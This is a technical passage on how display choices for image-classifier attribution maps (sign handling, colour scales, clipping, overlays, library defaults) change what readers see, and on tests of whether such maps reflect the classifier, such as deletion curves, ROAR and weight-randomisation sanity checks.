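Suppose a gradient method gives a pixel's red, green and blue values the attributions 3, −1 and −2. Adding them gives 0, adding their absolute values gives 6, and taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did, gives 3. The pixel can therefore look blank in a map that uses the first method but important in a map that uses either of the others.

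Captum, Meta's attribution library, adds up the three values and then takes the absolute value, so this pixel gets 0. An example in *Visualizing Results*, the plotting guide for the attribution library Zennit, takes the absolute values before adding them up, so the pixel gets 6.

Summing the signed values across colour channels suits integrated gradients because it preserves completeness, so the finished map still adds up to the change in score. Plain gradients have no such total to preserve, so absolute values, which can't cancel out, are safer for them.

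### Keeping or dropping the sign

Captum can display both positive and negative values, only positive values, only negative values or absolute values. Pixel 4 looks different in each of the both-sign, positive-only and absolute-value displays.

| Display | Pixels 1 to 4 | What pixel 4 seems to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 2, 2, 2, −3 | Opposes the class |
| Absolute values | 2, 2, 2, 3 | Matters most |
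| Positive values only | 2, 2, 2, 0 | Nothing |

The absolute-value display correctly gives pixel 4 the strongest colour, since its attribution is the largest in magnitude. But many readers take a strong colour as support for the class, and pixel 4 counts against it. The positive-only display removes pixel 4, so it looks the same as a pixel that the classifier ignores.

In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) warn that maps of two very different networks can look alike when the sign of the values is dropped. But many negative values lie right next to positive ones along edges, where they add clutter but little information. They therefore advise showing experts both signs at first, then hiding the negative values if they turn out to be mostly redundant.

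### Where zero falls on the scale

A signed map needs a diverging colour scale, which has a neutral colour in the middle and a different hue on each side. A common one runs from blue through white to red. If we number the positions on it from 0 (blue) to 1 (red), white is at 0.5. There are two usual ways to place an attribution $a$ on this scale:

$$c_{\text{symmetric}} = \frac{a + m}{2m}, \qquad c_{\text{min-max}} = \frac{a - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

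Here $m$ is the largest absolute value in the map, and $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values. For the four-pixel map, $m = 3$ and the values run from −3 to 2.

| Attribution | Symmetric | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83, fairly strong red | 1, full red |
| 0 | 0.5, white | 0.6, faint red |
| −0.5 | 0.42, faint blue | 0.5, white |
| −3 | 0, full blue | 0, full blue |

Symmetric scaling keeps zero white. If the values run from −3 to 2, min-max scaling puts white at their midpoint, −0.5, so a pixel with no effect looks faintly positive and one that counts weakly against the class looks neutral. It also gives −3 and 2 equally strong colours, although the effect at −3 is 1.5 times as large.

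The shift can go the other way. Zennit's guide uses an artificial map with values from −0.5 to 1, where white falls at 0.25. Zero then looks faintly blue, and the map seems mostly negative. The guide calls symmetric scaling the best choice for most signed maps. But Zennit defaults to the combination the guide warns about, min-max scaling with blue-white-red colours.

Min-max scaling is most misleading on a diverging scale when all the values are positive. A RISE map of a probability might run from 0.2 to 0.6. On a blue-white-red scale, its lowest pixels would be solid blue, as if they opposed the class, even though RISE values have no meaningful sign. DIANNA, a library that includes RISE, by default stretches such a scale over the map's full range of values.

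Maps without a meaningful sign need a colour scale that runs in one direction, such as white to red. Min-max scaling works better for these maps, but Zennit's guide recommends fixing the lower end at zero for absolute values. Otherwise the smallest attribution gets the colour meant for zero, however large it is.

### Clipping the largest values

Attribution maps tend to have a few very large values and many small ones. If brightness is proportional to value, with the largest value at full brightness, most of the map is too dark to see.

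Sundararajan and colleagues measured how much of a map this hides, using 63 images. In an image of about a million pixels, the 150,000 or so with the highest attribution held 80% of the total, but only about the top 500 were visible. The figures were similar for integrated gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation.

In one photo that the network labelled "fireboat", the visible pixels mainly marked jets of water on the left. Jets on the right and the boat itself stayed dark. The top 500 pixels accounted for 7.7% of the total attribution.

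So much disappears because brightness is scaled to the highest attribution. In the fireboat map, the highest attribution was about 25 times that of the pixel where the running total, counted from the highest pixel down, reached 75% of all positive attribution. Screens usually have brightness levels from 0 to 255, so if the highest pixel gets 255, this one gets about 10 and looks black, as do those ranked below it.

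Clipping solves the problem by lowering every value above some limit to that limit. When Sundararajan and colleagues clipped the map at the 99th percentile, the ratio fell from 25 to 5 and the pixel's brightness rose to about 50, which is visible. But the top 1% of pixels then all look equally strong. Similarly, clipping the four-pixel map at 2 in both directions gives (2, 2, 2, −2), which hides that pixel 4 has the strongest effect.

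Clipping rules that sound alike can have very different results. By default, Captum clips the top 2% of the total attribution, not 2% of the pixels. In the fireboat map, where 500 pixels held 7.7% of the total, the top 2% belongs to at most about 130 pixels. Clipping at the 99th percentile affects about 10,000 pixels in an image of a million. Captum's default would therefore probably leave much more of such a map too faint to see than clipping at the 99th percentile would.

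### One scale per image or one for all

Most software scales each map by its largest value, so the strongest pixel always gets the strongest colour. If we divided the four-pixel classifier's score by 100, the attributions would shrink to (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, −0.03), but the picture would look the same. A reader therefore can't tell from the colours whether the highlighted parts changed the score a lot or hardly at all.

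Scaling matters for maps of probabilities, which fade when the network is nearly certain, because it brings the faint values back to full colour. Captum issues a warning that the picture may be misleading if the value it divides by is below 0.00001. Only the person running the code gets this warning, so someone who later sees the picture in a report won't know about it.

Scaling each map separately also prevents comparison between maps. If one class has attributions of up to 3 and another has attributions of up to 0.3, their separately scaled maps look equally strong. A copy of SHAP's plotting code hosted by Snyk avoids this by using the same limits for all the maps in a figure, so the second map would have at most a tenth of the first one's colour strength.

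A shared scale can make weak maps too pale to read. In the GitHub discussion *Improve contrast of interaction heatmaps*, a user of a package for explaining models proposed scaling each plot separately to increase contrast. A developer replied that early versions had done this before the package switched to one range for all plots. Separate scaling is better for seeing where the evidence lies in a single image, but any comparison of strength needs a common scale.

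A colour bar with numbers would solve much of the problem for separately scaled maps, but Captum leaves it out by default. Turning it on doesn't help much, because Captum rescales the attributions before plotting them, so the bar for a map of absolute values runs from 0 to 1 whatever the original values were. SHAP plots the original values, so its bar shows how large they are. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend labelling each map with the class, the prediction score and the meaning of the colours.

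### Sequential, diverging and rainbow scales

A sequential scale gets steadily lighter or darker from one end to the other. It suits maps of absolute values and other maps without a meaningful sign. Examples are white-to-blue and viridis, which runs from dark purple through green to yellow. A diverging scale suits signed maps. If we put the signed four-pixel map on a white-to-blue scale instead, pixel 4 would be white, and a pixel with no effect would be medium blue.

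Grad-CAM overlays often use jet, a rainbow scale that runs from dark blue through cyan, green and yellow to dark red. Its brightness doesn't rise steadily with the value. By the standard formula for screen colours, pure blue is 7% as bright as white, cyan 79%, yellow 93% and red 21%. In a black-and-white printout, the most important areas are therefore darker than moderately important ones.

Jet's changes of hue also create boundaries that aren't in the data. Enlarging a Grad-CAM grid produces a smooth fall between adjacent cells with the values 1 and 0, but jet shows this fall as bands of red, yellow, cyan and blue, which can look like separate regions. ELI5, another explanation library, offers jet as an option but uses viridis for its heat maps by default, which avoids most of this problem.

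About one in twelve men of northern European descent, and far fewer women, have trouble telling red from green. Captum's scale for signed maps runs from red through white to green, and its strongest red and green are similarly dark, at about 21% and 15% of the brightness of white. Someone who can't tell the two colours apart sees stronger values as darker, whatever their sign. For the four-pixel map, this is almost the same as showing the absolute values (2, 2, 2, 3). Blue and red are much easier for these readers to tell apart, so a blue-white-red scale is a better default, although it still loses the sign in black and white because both ends are dark.

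People also tend to read darker colours as larger amounts. Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026) tested this tendency in *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*. They showed people blue maps of invented animal sightings on a white background and asked which side had more sightings. The map's legend assigned larger values to darker blue in half the trials and to lighter blue in the other half.

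In the first experiment, 167 people answered with no time limit, typically in about 2 seconds. Correct answers came about 0.17 seconds faster when darker colours stood for larger values than when lighter colours did. Roughly half the participants also had a second task, watching for phone messages that mentioned pets. They made significantly more errors when lighter colours stood for larger values, but the other participants did not. In the second experiment, 117 people had 1.75 seconds per map. Those with a second task missed the deadline less often when darker colours stood for larger values, as long as the larger values were also at the top of the legend.

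The experiments used other kinds of maps, with legends, which many saliency maps lack. Without a legend, people have little to go on except their expectations. White-to-blue scales fit the expectation that darker means more, but viridis and black-to-white scales don't. However, Kim and colleagues list other tendencies that may counteract this one, such as reading more opaque or more saturated colours as larger amounts. A bright, saturated patch on a dark map may therefore look important, but the experiments don't establish how people would read it.

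### What red and blue stand for

The field has no standard colour convention. In a SHAP map, red marks the parts of the image that support the class and blue marks those that oppose it. In a rainbow Grad-CAM overlay, blue means little importance. Because standard Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, blue covers parts that opposed the class as well as parts that had no effect. Someone used to SHAP might take a blue Grad-CAM background to mean that the whole background counted against the class.

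In a SHAP map, a red patch supports the class. Captum, like Sundararajan and colleagues, uses green for positive values and red for negative ones, so a red patch in their maps opposes the class.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) explains the distance between two items inside a network. In its maps of a bee photo compared with a photo of a fly, for example, red marks the parts that bring the two closer together, such as the wings, and blue marks the parts that drive them apart, such as the stripes. Red therefore marks the parts that lower the number being explained, whereas in most signed maps it marks the parts that raise it. This choice is sensible if red means "similar".

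| Kind of map | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Supports the class | Opposes the class |
| Captum, both signs | Opposes the class | Not used |
| Captum, absolute values | Not used | Important, in either direction |
| Grad-CAM in a rainbow scale | Most important | Little importance, or opposes the class |
| Meijer and Bos | Lowers the distance | Raises the distance |

### Software defaults

Default settings produce different pictures in different libraries. Seldon's Alibi library has almost the same options as Captum, and the defaults listed in *alibi.utils.visualization* match Captum's. By default, the image function in LIME's own Python package shows the five strongest supporting segments and applies no colour scale. If the user asks for both signs, it tints supporting segments green and opposing ones red.

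The last column of the table shows what each default does to pixel 4 in the map (2, 2, 2, −3). For LIME, each pixel is its own segment.

| Library | Values shown | Clipping | Range of the colour scale | Colours | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, Alibi | Absolute | Top 2% of total attribution | Zero to the clipped maximum | White to blue | Darkest blue |
| SHAP | Both signs | 99.9th percentile | Symmetric, shared within a figure | Blue, transparent, red | Full blue |
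| Zennit | Both signs | None | Minimum to maximum | Blue, white, red | Full blue |
| LIME | Positive | None, but only five segments | None | The photo's own | Left out |

Pixel 4 is the deepest blue in the pictures from Captum, Alibi, SHAP and Zennit. In Captum and Alibi this means that pixel 4 matters most, but in SHAP and Zennit it means that pixel 4 opposes the class. The other three pixels are a lighter blue in Captum's picture and red in SHAP's. A reader who sees only one picture can't tell from the colours which convention applies. The SHAP reference page for image plots lists the colour scale as a setting but doesn't explain the colours.

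SHAP's default suits signed maps best, because it shows zero in a neutral colour and limits the effect of extreme values. SignXAI, a smaller library, similarly clips at the 99th percentile of absolute values and uses a symmetric blue-white-red scale. Captum's default is reasonable for plain gradients. For integrated gradients, showing both signs is better, because the default hides whether a pixel supports or opposes the prediction.

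### Laying the map over the photograph

Readers usually need to see the photo and the map together to know what a coloured patch refers to. A common solution is to draw the map half-transparent over a grey version of the photo, which Captum and Alibi offer as an option. The grey version keeps the photo's colours from mixing with the map's, but its light and dark areas still lighten or darken the map's colours.

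A solid red pixel at half opacity looks dark red over a black part of the photo and pink over a white part. On the original blue-white-red scale, that pink stands for a value half as strong. Two pixels with the same attribution can therefore look different, and if people read darker colours as higher values, they may judge a black dog more important than a white one. White, the colour for zero, also turns the photo's black areas grey, so the photo loses contrast where the attribution is zero.

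SHAP's plotting code reduces the problem by drawing the grey photo at 15% opacity and making near-zero values transparent. The map's colours then stay close to their true strength, but the photo is harder to see.

Captum can also multiply the photo by the map, which turns unimportant parts black. Like gradient times input, this hides the importance of pixels that are already black in the photo. It also can't show positive and negative values at the same time.

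Sundararajan and colleagues recommend letting the user switch between the photo and the map or, failing that, drawing outlines. Their software fills small holes in the map and removes stray specks. It then groups connected pixels into regions, adds up the attribution in each, and draws only the borders of the regions with the highest totals. The photo stays visible inside the outlines. Filling holes and removing specks can discard real evidence, because a network may rely on a fine texture that looks like noise, so they suggest making this cleaning a separate setting.

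### What eye doctors preferred

To compare the displays, Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to examine photos of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Each photo went to two of the doctors, who assessed it and then chose which of two displays of the same attributions better supported their assessment.

The first test, on 87 photos, compared a simple display with no clipping to one that capped the top 5% of values and set the bottom 30% to zero. The doctors preferred the simple display about two to one. They said the simple display missed important features more often, but the clipped one highlighted irrelevant features more often. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that they had clipped too strongly, and suggest a slider to let users set the limit.

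The second comparison, on 51 photos, compared the clipped display with outlines. The doctors preferred the outlines, again by about two to one, although the outlines missed features more often. When they chose the clipped display, they gave features missing from the outlines as a reason in 31 of 36 cases. The study didn't compare the simple display directly with the outlines, so it doesn't show which is better.

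It also measured preference, not whether the doctors made better diagnoses. The network may use a feature that a doctor considers irrelevant. In one retinal photo, the clipped map highlighted a notch at the edge of the image, which isn't a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to use the notch because certain cameras produced more pictures of certain stages of the disease. The right amount of clipping may therefore differ between a doctor making a diagnosis, who would want the notch hidden, and a developer looking for shortcuts, who would want to see it.

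### Masks, contours and heatmaps

A display can also simplify the values instead of showing them all. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, compared three ways of drawing Grad-CAM maps:

- A mask shows only the parts of the photo whose value is above a threshold.
- Contours are lines that join points of equal value, as on a hiking map. The study used five levels.
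- A heatmap gives every value its own colour, in this case from dark red for low values to bright yellow for high ones.

Ninety people took part, 30 for each type of display. In each of 60 trials, they saw one map drawn with nine settings and selected every version that captured the outlined object well. Depending on the display, the versions differed in the threshold, the lowest contour or the values at which the heatmap's colours stopped changing. Zhao and colleagues chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly, because they expected the display to matter most for those.

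People accepted more versions when the map overlapped more with the object, but how many more depended on the display. An increase of 0.1 in overlap, where 1 is complete overlap, led people to accept about 0.85 more of the nine versions with contours, 0.80 more with heatmaps and 0.44 more with masks. The difference between contours and heatmaps wasn't significant. One map of a polar bear had bright areas over the upper and lower body, with a darker band between them. One participant accepted six of the heatmap versions, while another accepted only three of the masks, which split the bear in two.

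Contours and heatmaps show which parts of a map are weak, so people can discount them. A mask shows every part above the threshold in the same way. This also explains why people tolerated maps that spread beyond the object better than maps that covered too little of it. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map spread too far and 2.4 when it covered too little, and the difference was clearest with contours and heatmaps.

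The threshold people preferred depended on the map. If a map spilled over the object, they preferred a higher threshold, which shrank the visible area to fit the object better. Adjusting the threshold separately for each image can make a poorly placed map look well placed, so a paper that shows masks should use one threshold throughout and state it.

The participants judged only whether a map matched an object and didn't try to predict what the classifier would do. A map that spreads onto the grass around a cow may be the one that is faithful to the classifier. The study also covered only Grad-CAM, whose smooth blobs suit contour lines. Integrated gradients vary so much from pixel to pixel that the lines would probably tangle.

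### Two colour schemes for fractures

*Evidence-based XAI* (Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of spinal X-rays in which accuracy differed with the colour scheme of the saliency maps. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays with the help of a classifier and its Grad-CAM maps. Eight saw maps in a traditional red-blue scale, where the colour showed how important each part of the image was. The other eight saw maps in which the hue showed the classifier's prediction, with red for a fracture and blue for no fracture, and stronger colours marked more important parts.

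A physician in an earlier study had suggested the second scheme, which was supposed to be more intuitive. But the group with the traditional colours was 4.9 percentage points more accurate. The difference was 9.7 points among doctors with less than five years' experience, and 4.1 points, which wasn't significant, among the more experienced ones. Famiglini and colleagues think this is because doctors were already familiar with the traditional colours.

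This result calls for caution, partly because the traditional group read the classifier's verdict as text, while the other group had to infer it from the colour of the map. The text could account for some or all of the difference. The gap of 4.9 points is also less than one X-ray per doctor. Famiglini and colleagues appear to have resampled the 16 doctors' accuracy figures into samples of 100, which would make the result look more certain than 16 people can justify.

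The figures are also not quite consistent. The gap was 8.3 points for maps from the network's second-to-last layer and 5.6 points for maps from the last layer. Each doctor saw nine maps of each kind, so the overall gap should be about 7 points, not 4.9.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, found only one other study among the 68 in her review that varied how the same maps were displayed. People in that study performed equally well whether a heatmap marked the important parts or a blur covered the rest. Müller concludes that the display seems to have little effect. With only two studies, one of which mixed colour with text, it is too early to say that any colour scheme leads to better decisions.

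## Testing whether a map reflects the classifier

Real photographs have no correct map to compare against, so researchers test for things that should be true if a map is faithful. For example, hiding the highest-ranked pixels should lower the classifier's score, and changing the network's weights should change the map. The tests often disagree because each is also affected by something other than faithfulness.

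### Deletion curves and the fill

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the usual way to sum up a deletion test, the area under the curve of scores, where a smaller area is better. For an image of $n$ pixels, this is essentially the average score

$$A = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f\big(x_{\{i_1,\ldots,i_k\}}\big)$$

where $x_{\{i_1,\ldots,i_k\}}$ is the image with a fill in place of its $k$ highest-ranked pixels.

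In the four-pixel example, integrated gradients gives (2, 2, 2, −3), so pixel 4 goes last and the other three are tied. The test could equally follow the order 1, 2, 3, 4 or the order 3, 1, 2, 4. With a black fill, the first order gives the scores 3, −1, −1, −3 and 0. The table shows the average score for both orders with each of three fills.

| Fill | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 3, 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|
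| Black | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Mid-grey | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| White | 3 | 3 |

The two orders tie with a black fill, but the first is better with a grey one. With a white fill the image never changes, so every map gets the same result.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured how much such choices matter for real networks. They ran the deletion test in 40 set-ups, combining five fills, four numbers of segments and two versions of ResNet-50. In each set-up they used 100 photos to rank a handful of attribution methods and a random map, and they got 17 different rankings in all. When the fill was patches from random training photos, integrated gradients beat LRP and the plain gradient. When a generative model produced the fill, LRP came first and integrated gradients last. Blücher and colleagues point out that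 someone promoting a method could therefore choose a set-up in which it wins.

### Unnatural images

Part of any fall in score comes from the altered image looking strange. Jain and colleagues, for example, got predictions of "crossword puzzle" when they blacked out patches. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared random removal with methods such as Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. It concluded that deletion curves fall both because the image loses information and because removal leaves isolated pixels, which the network has never seen in training. A map with scattered high values could therefore get a steep curve just because deleting those pixels turns the photo into speckle.

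A more natural fill reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled the gaps from the surrounding image and compared integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion on two networks. With integrated gradients, the classifier's score fell by far the most steeply at first, then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples (images with small changes that happen to fool a network), which the other two methods did not produce. A map can therefore do well on the deletion test by picking out a few pixels that break the prediction, even if those pixels aren't the evidence for it.

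How strange an altered image is also depends on the network. Blücher and colleagues used two ResNet-50s with the same architecture, but one had been trained with a more elaborate procedure that included heavily altered images. That network often stayed confident in the right class when plain patches covered much of the photo, while the other did not. To compare the set-ups, the researchers removed segments at random and measured how much confidence in the original class remained. The fill affected this measure most, with a typical spread of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for the number of segments and 0.04 for their shape.

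### Removing pixels in both orders

We can also run the test backwards, removing the lowest-ranked pixels first. If the map is faithful, the score should then stay high for as long as possible. This version gave 23 different rankings in the same 40 set-ups, so it is no more consistent on its own. With the two fills described above, the two rankings swapped, with integrated gradients last for patches from other photos and first for generated content.

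Blücher and colleagues explain the disagreement by comparing each curve with the one for random removal. If the score drops sharply whatever we remove, even a perfect map can't make it fall much faster, so the deletion test barely distinguishes good maps from bad ones. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first distinguishes them better, because a good map can keep the score well above the random curve. If the score stays high after most random removals, the deletion test distinguishes them better instead.

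Their symmetric relevance gain adds up the two improvements over random removal. If $R$ is the area for random removal, $A_{\text{high}}$ the area when the highest-ranked parts go first and $A_{\text{low}}$ the area when the lowest-ranked parts go first, then

$$(R - A_{\text{high}}) + (A_{\text{low}} - R) = A_{\text{low}} - A_{\text{high}}$$

so $R$ cancels out. In the four-pixel example with a black fill, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 has an average score of −0.4, the reverse order has 2.6, and random orders average about 0.8. The symmetric score is 2.6 − (−0.4) = 3. A random map gets zero on average.

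If the insertion and deletion tests use the same fill, the symmetric score is the insertion score minus the deletion score. This is because removing the lowest-ranked pixels first produces the same images, in reverse order, as adding the highest-ranked pixels first to an empty image.

The symmetric score gave only 7 different rankings across the 40 set-ups, and these differed mainly in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across set-ups fell from 0.011 and 0.013 in the one-sided tests to 0.0005. This makes the symmetric score a better default than either test alone, but it still depends on the fill. In the four-pixel example, it drops from 3 to 1.9 with a grey fill and to 0 with a white one. Rankings that agree could also share an error, since all of them come from images with parts missing.

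### Retraining after removal

If the problem is that the network has never seen incomplete images, we can train one on them. The best-known test of this kind is ROAR (remove and retrain), by Hooker and colleagues. It makes a map for every image in a dataset, removes the highest-ranked pixels from each, and trains a new network on what remains. If the maps found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. According to Cai and colleagues, many popular methods did no better than random removal in Hooker's experiments.

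The new network can learn from evidence that the original ignored, so that result does not prove the maps are unfaithful. Suppose an image has two clues to its class and the original network uses only one. A faithful map marks that clue, ROAR removes it, and the new network learns to use the other. The map then gets a poor result even though it is faithful. Negative attributions cause a similar problem, because ROAR leaves those pixels in the image and they can still reveal the class, as with the handwritten digits described earlier.

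Cai and colleagues tried two changes to ROAR. One removes pixels by the size of their attribution, whatever its sign. The other keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, which tests whether they contain enough evidence to recognise the class, but not whether they contain all of it. In one example, where a tenth of each image was kept, retraining on the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest gave an accuracy more than 20% higher than retraining on those left by ROAR, although the two sets of images looked alike. Removing pixels by size of attribution gave the lowest accuracy, 6% below random removal.

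Training a whole network for each method and each amount of removal is also slow. Cai and colleagues suggest adjusting only the final layer, on a tenth of the images and for a tenth of the usual training time, which makes the test about 100 times faster. The rest of the original network stays unchanged, so the result better reflects the classifier the map was supposed to explain.

On three small datasets, integrated gradients did best in the new tests. On full-sized photos, methods with a baseline generally did best on a ResNet-50, but integrated gradients did no better than random on a Swin transformer. This may be because slopes cancel along its path. For the function $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ and the image (1, 1), the two inputs are equal at every point on the path from a black baseline, so the slopes are zero and integrated gradients gives both inputs 0. Yet blackening either one raises the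 score from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the images on the path makes the inputs unequal, and a noisy version of integrated gradients did much better on the transformer.

Cai and colleagues treat the success of integrated gradients on the small datasets as a sign that their tests work, because theory predicts that success. This is partly circular, since a test is meant to check whether the theory holds for real networks. Integrated gradients also had an advantage because its baseline matched the fill used to remove pixels. Blücher and colleagues found a similar advantage for Shapley values, which did best when the method and the test used the same fill.

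### Images with a known answer

A test is more convincing when its designers know what the classifier must have used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put a digit and another shape in the same image and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the other shape. A faithful map should mark the digit for the first network and the other shape for the second. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object. In a version with photographs side by side, when the label depended on the photograph of an espresso, the maps marked only the espresso.

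Another design joins four photos of different classes into a mosaic and measures how much of the positive attribution falls on photos of the target class. It works with an ordinary classifier, but the result is less certain because a photo of a wolf may contain real evidence for "husky". Some researchers build the classifier instead. To test ShapBPT, Rashid and colleagues built one that scores an image by counting an object's visible pixels.

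These tests work well for detecting maps that mark the wrong object, but they are much less useful for checking which pixels matter within the right one, since a network trained to name digits might use the whole outline or just one corner. A method that works on two simple shapes may also fail on a large network that uses thousands of overlapping cues.

More than one map can be correct even when the complete formula is known. We can use the four-pixel formula to reject the Grad-CAM map (1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75), which gives pixel 4 the wrong sign. But we can't use it to choose between (4, 4, 2, −3), which correctly shows how far the score falls when each pixel alone turns black, and (2, 2, 2, −3), which correctly divides the total score among the pixels.

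### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested maps by changing the network instead of the image. They replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and made a new map at each stage. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a lot. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

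| Method | Effect of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes clearly |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The signs change, but the outline of the object stays |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes |

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, did worst. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network. With integrated gradients, a bird's shape remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of layers. A developer judging by eye could mistake a scrambled network's map for a sensible explanation.

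The test with shuffled labels gave similar results. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mostly in sign.

### Absolute values, noise and layers left intact

For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps before and after scrambling stayed similar when compared by absolute value, but the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that also concluded that integrated gradients passes if the test uses signed maps.

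We can produce this effect by reversing every sign in the four-pixel formula. The integrated gradients map changes from (2, 2, 2, −3) to (−2, −2, −2, 3). The signed map shows that the new classifier does the exact opposite of the old one, but the absolute values are the same.

Some of the surviving outline is also legitimate. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution in any network, so a digit on a black background keeps its outline no matter how much we scramble the weights.

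The measure of similarity causes a different problem. One common choice, SSIM, compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and so the whole factor is close to zero. Binder and colleagues proved that, among maps without negative covariance, unrelated ones get the lowest expected similarity. A method that ignored the network and drew random noise would pass with top marks. Plain gradients are noisy, which may explain part of their success.

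Scrambling from the top down also leaves more of the network intact than it seems. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, no weights above them can make the lake affect the class scores, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after scrambling. In networks with skip connections, Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after scrambling a layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should change only partly.

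They also ran a removal test with blurred patches on three convolutional networks. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although they did worse in the scrambling test. These results show that the scrambling test is a poor way to rank methods, but they don't prove that guided backpropagation is faithful, because removal tests have their own flaws. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* adds that the result of the scrambling test depends on the task, since guided backpropagation passed it on the images with two objects.

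### Revised scrambling tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two replacements. One scrambles the network from the bottom up. It also averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that a method gains less from noise. Gradient methods did worse on this test, and guided backpropagation did about the same. The largest difference between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

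The other replacement drops the similarity measure. It sorts a map's values into bins and calculates the entropy, $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$. Entropy is low when most values fall in a few bins and high when they spread evenly. A fully scrambled network gives less orderly outputs, so Hedström and colleagues expect the entropy of a faithful map to rise. If $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the one for the scrambled network, the score is

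$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The comparison covered ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method performed best on all four, and none of the maps became as disordered as random values, even after complete scrambling.

This score doesn't detect when values only change position, because the bins record how often each value occurs but not where. If scrambling changed the four-pixel map from (2, 2, 2, −3) to (−3, 2, 2, 2), the evidence against the class would move from one end of the image to the other, but the entropy would stay the same and the score would be zero.

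The original check is still useful for catching clear failures. If a map keeps the same values and signs after the network has lost everything it learned, it is unsuitable for debugging that network. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that a map reflects the classifier, because noise also passes.

### Small changes to the image

Maps can also change when the image and the prediction barely change. Adebayo and colleagues mention two groups that built attacks to manipulate saliency maps. In the four-pixel formula with the added ripple, for example, darkening pixel 3 from 1 to 0.997 lowers the score by only about 0.02 but changes that pixel's gradient from 7.6 to −2.4.

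This sensitivity varies greatly between networks. On the instability measure that Nishankar and colleagues used, where lower is more stable, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on a ResNet-50 and 17.2 on the standard vision transformer. They attribute the high score to a division in the Grad-CAM++ formula by a number that can come close to zero on that transformer. A low score doesn't show that a map is informative, because a map that never changes would also be perfectly stable. Attention rollout, which follows a transformer's attention weights through its layers, scored 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat.

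### Values for pixels or values for segments

Most comparisons pit whole methods against each other, such as RISE against LIME. These differ in several ways at once, so the winner doesn't show which difference mattered. Pihlgren and Främling (2025), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, took the methods that hide parts of an image and separated them into steps:

1. Divide the image into segments.
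2. Choose which segments to hide in each copy.
3. Decide whether to smooth the edges of the hidden areas.
4. Turn the classifier's scores into attributions with a formula, such as RISE's average or LIME's linear fit.
5. Give one value to each segment or one to each pixel.

In tests of many combinations of these options, the segmentation and the smoothing affected quality more than the formula did, although new methods often differ from old ones mainly in the formula. On average, giving each pixel its own value worked better than giving one to each segment.

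The four-pixel results are consistent with the formula having a small effect. With each pixel as its own segment and all copies weighted equally, LIME gives (2, 2, 2, −3), the same as the Shapley values. The RISE map (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, −1) ranks the pixels in the same order, so a test that uses only the order can't distinguish these formulas. Changing the segments or the hidden areas produces larger differences, because the classifier then receives different images.

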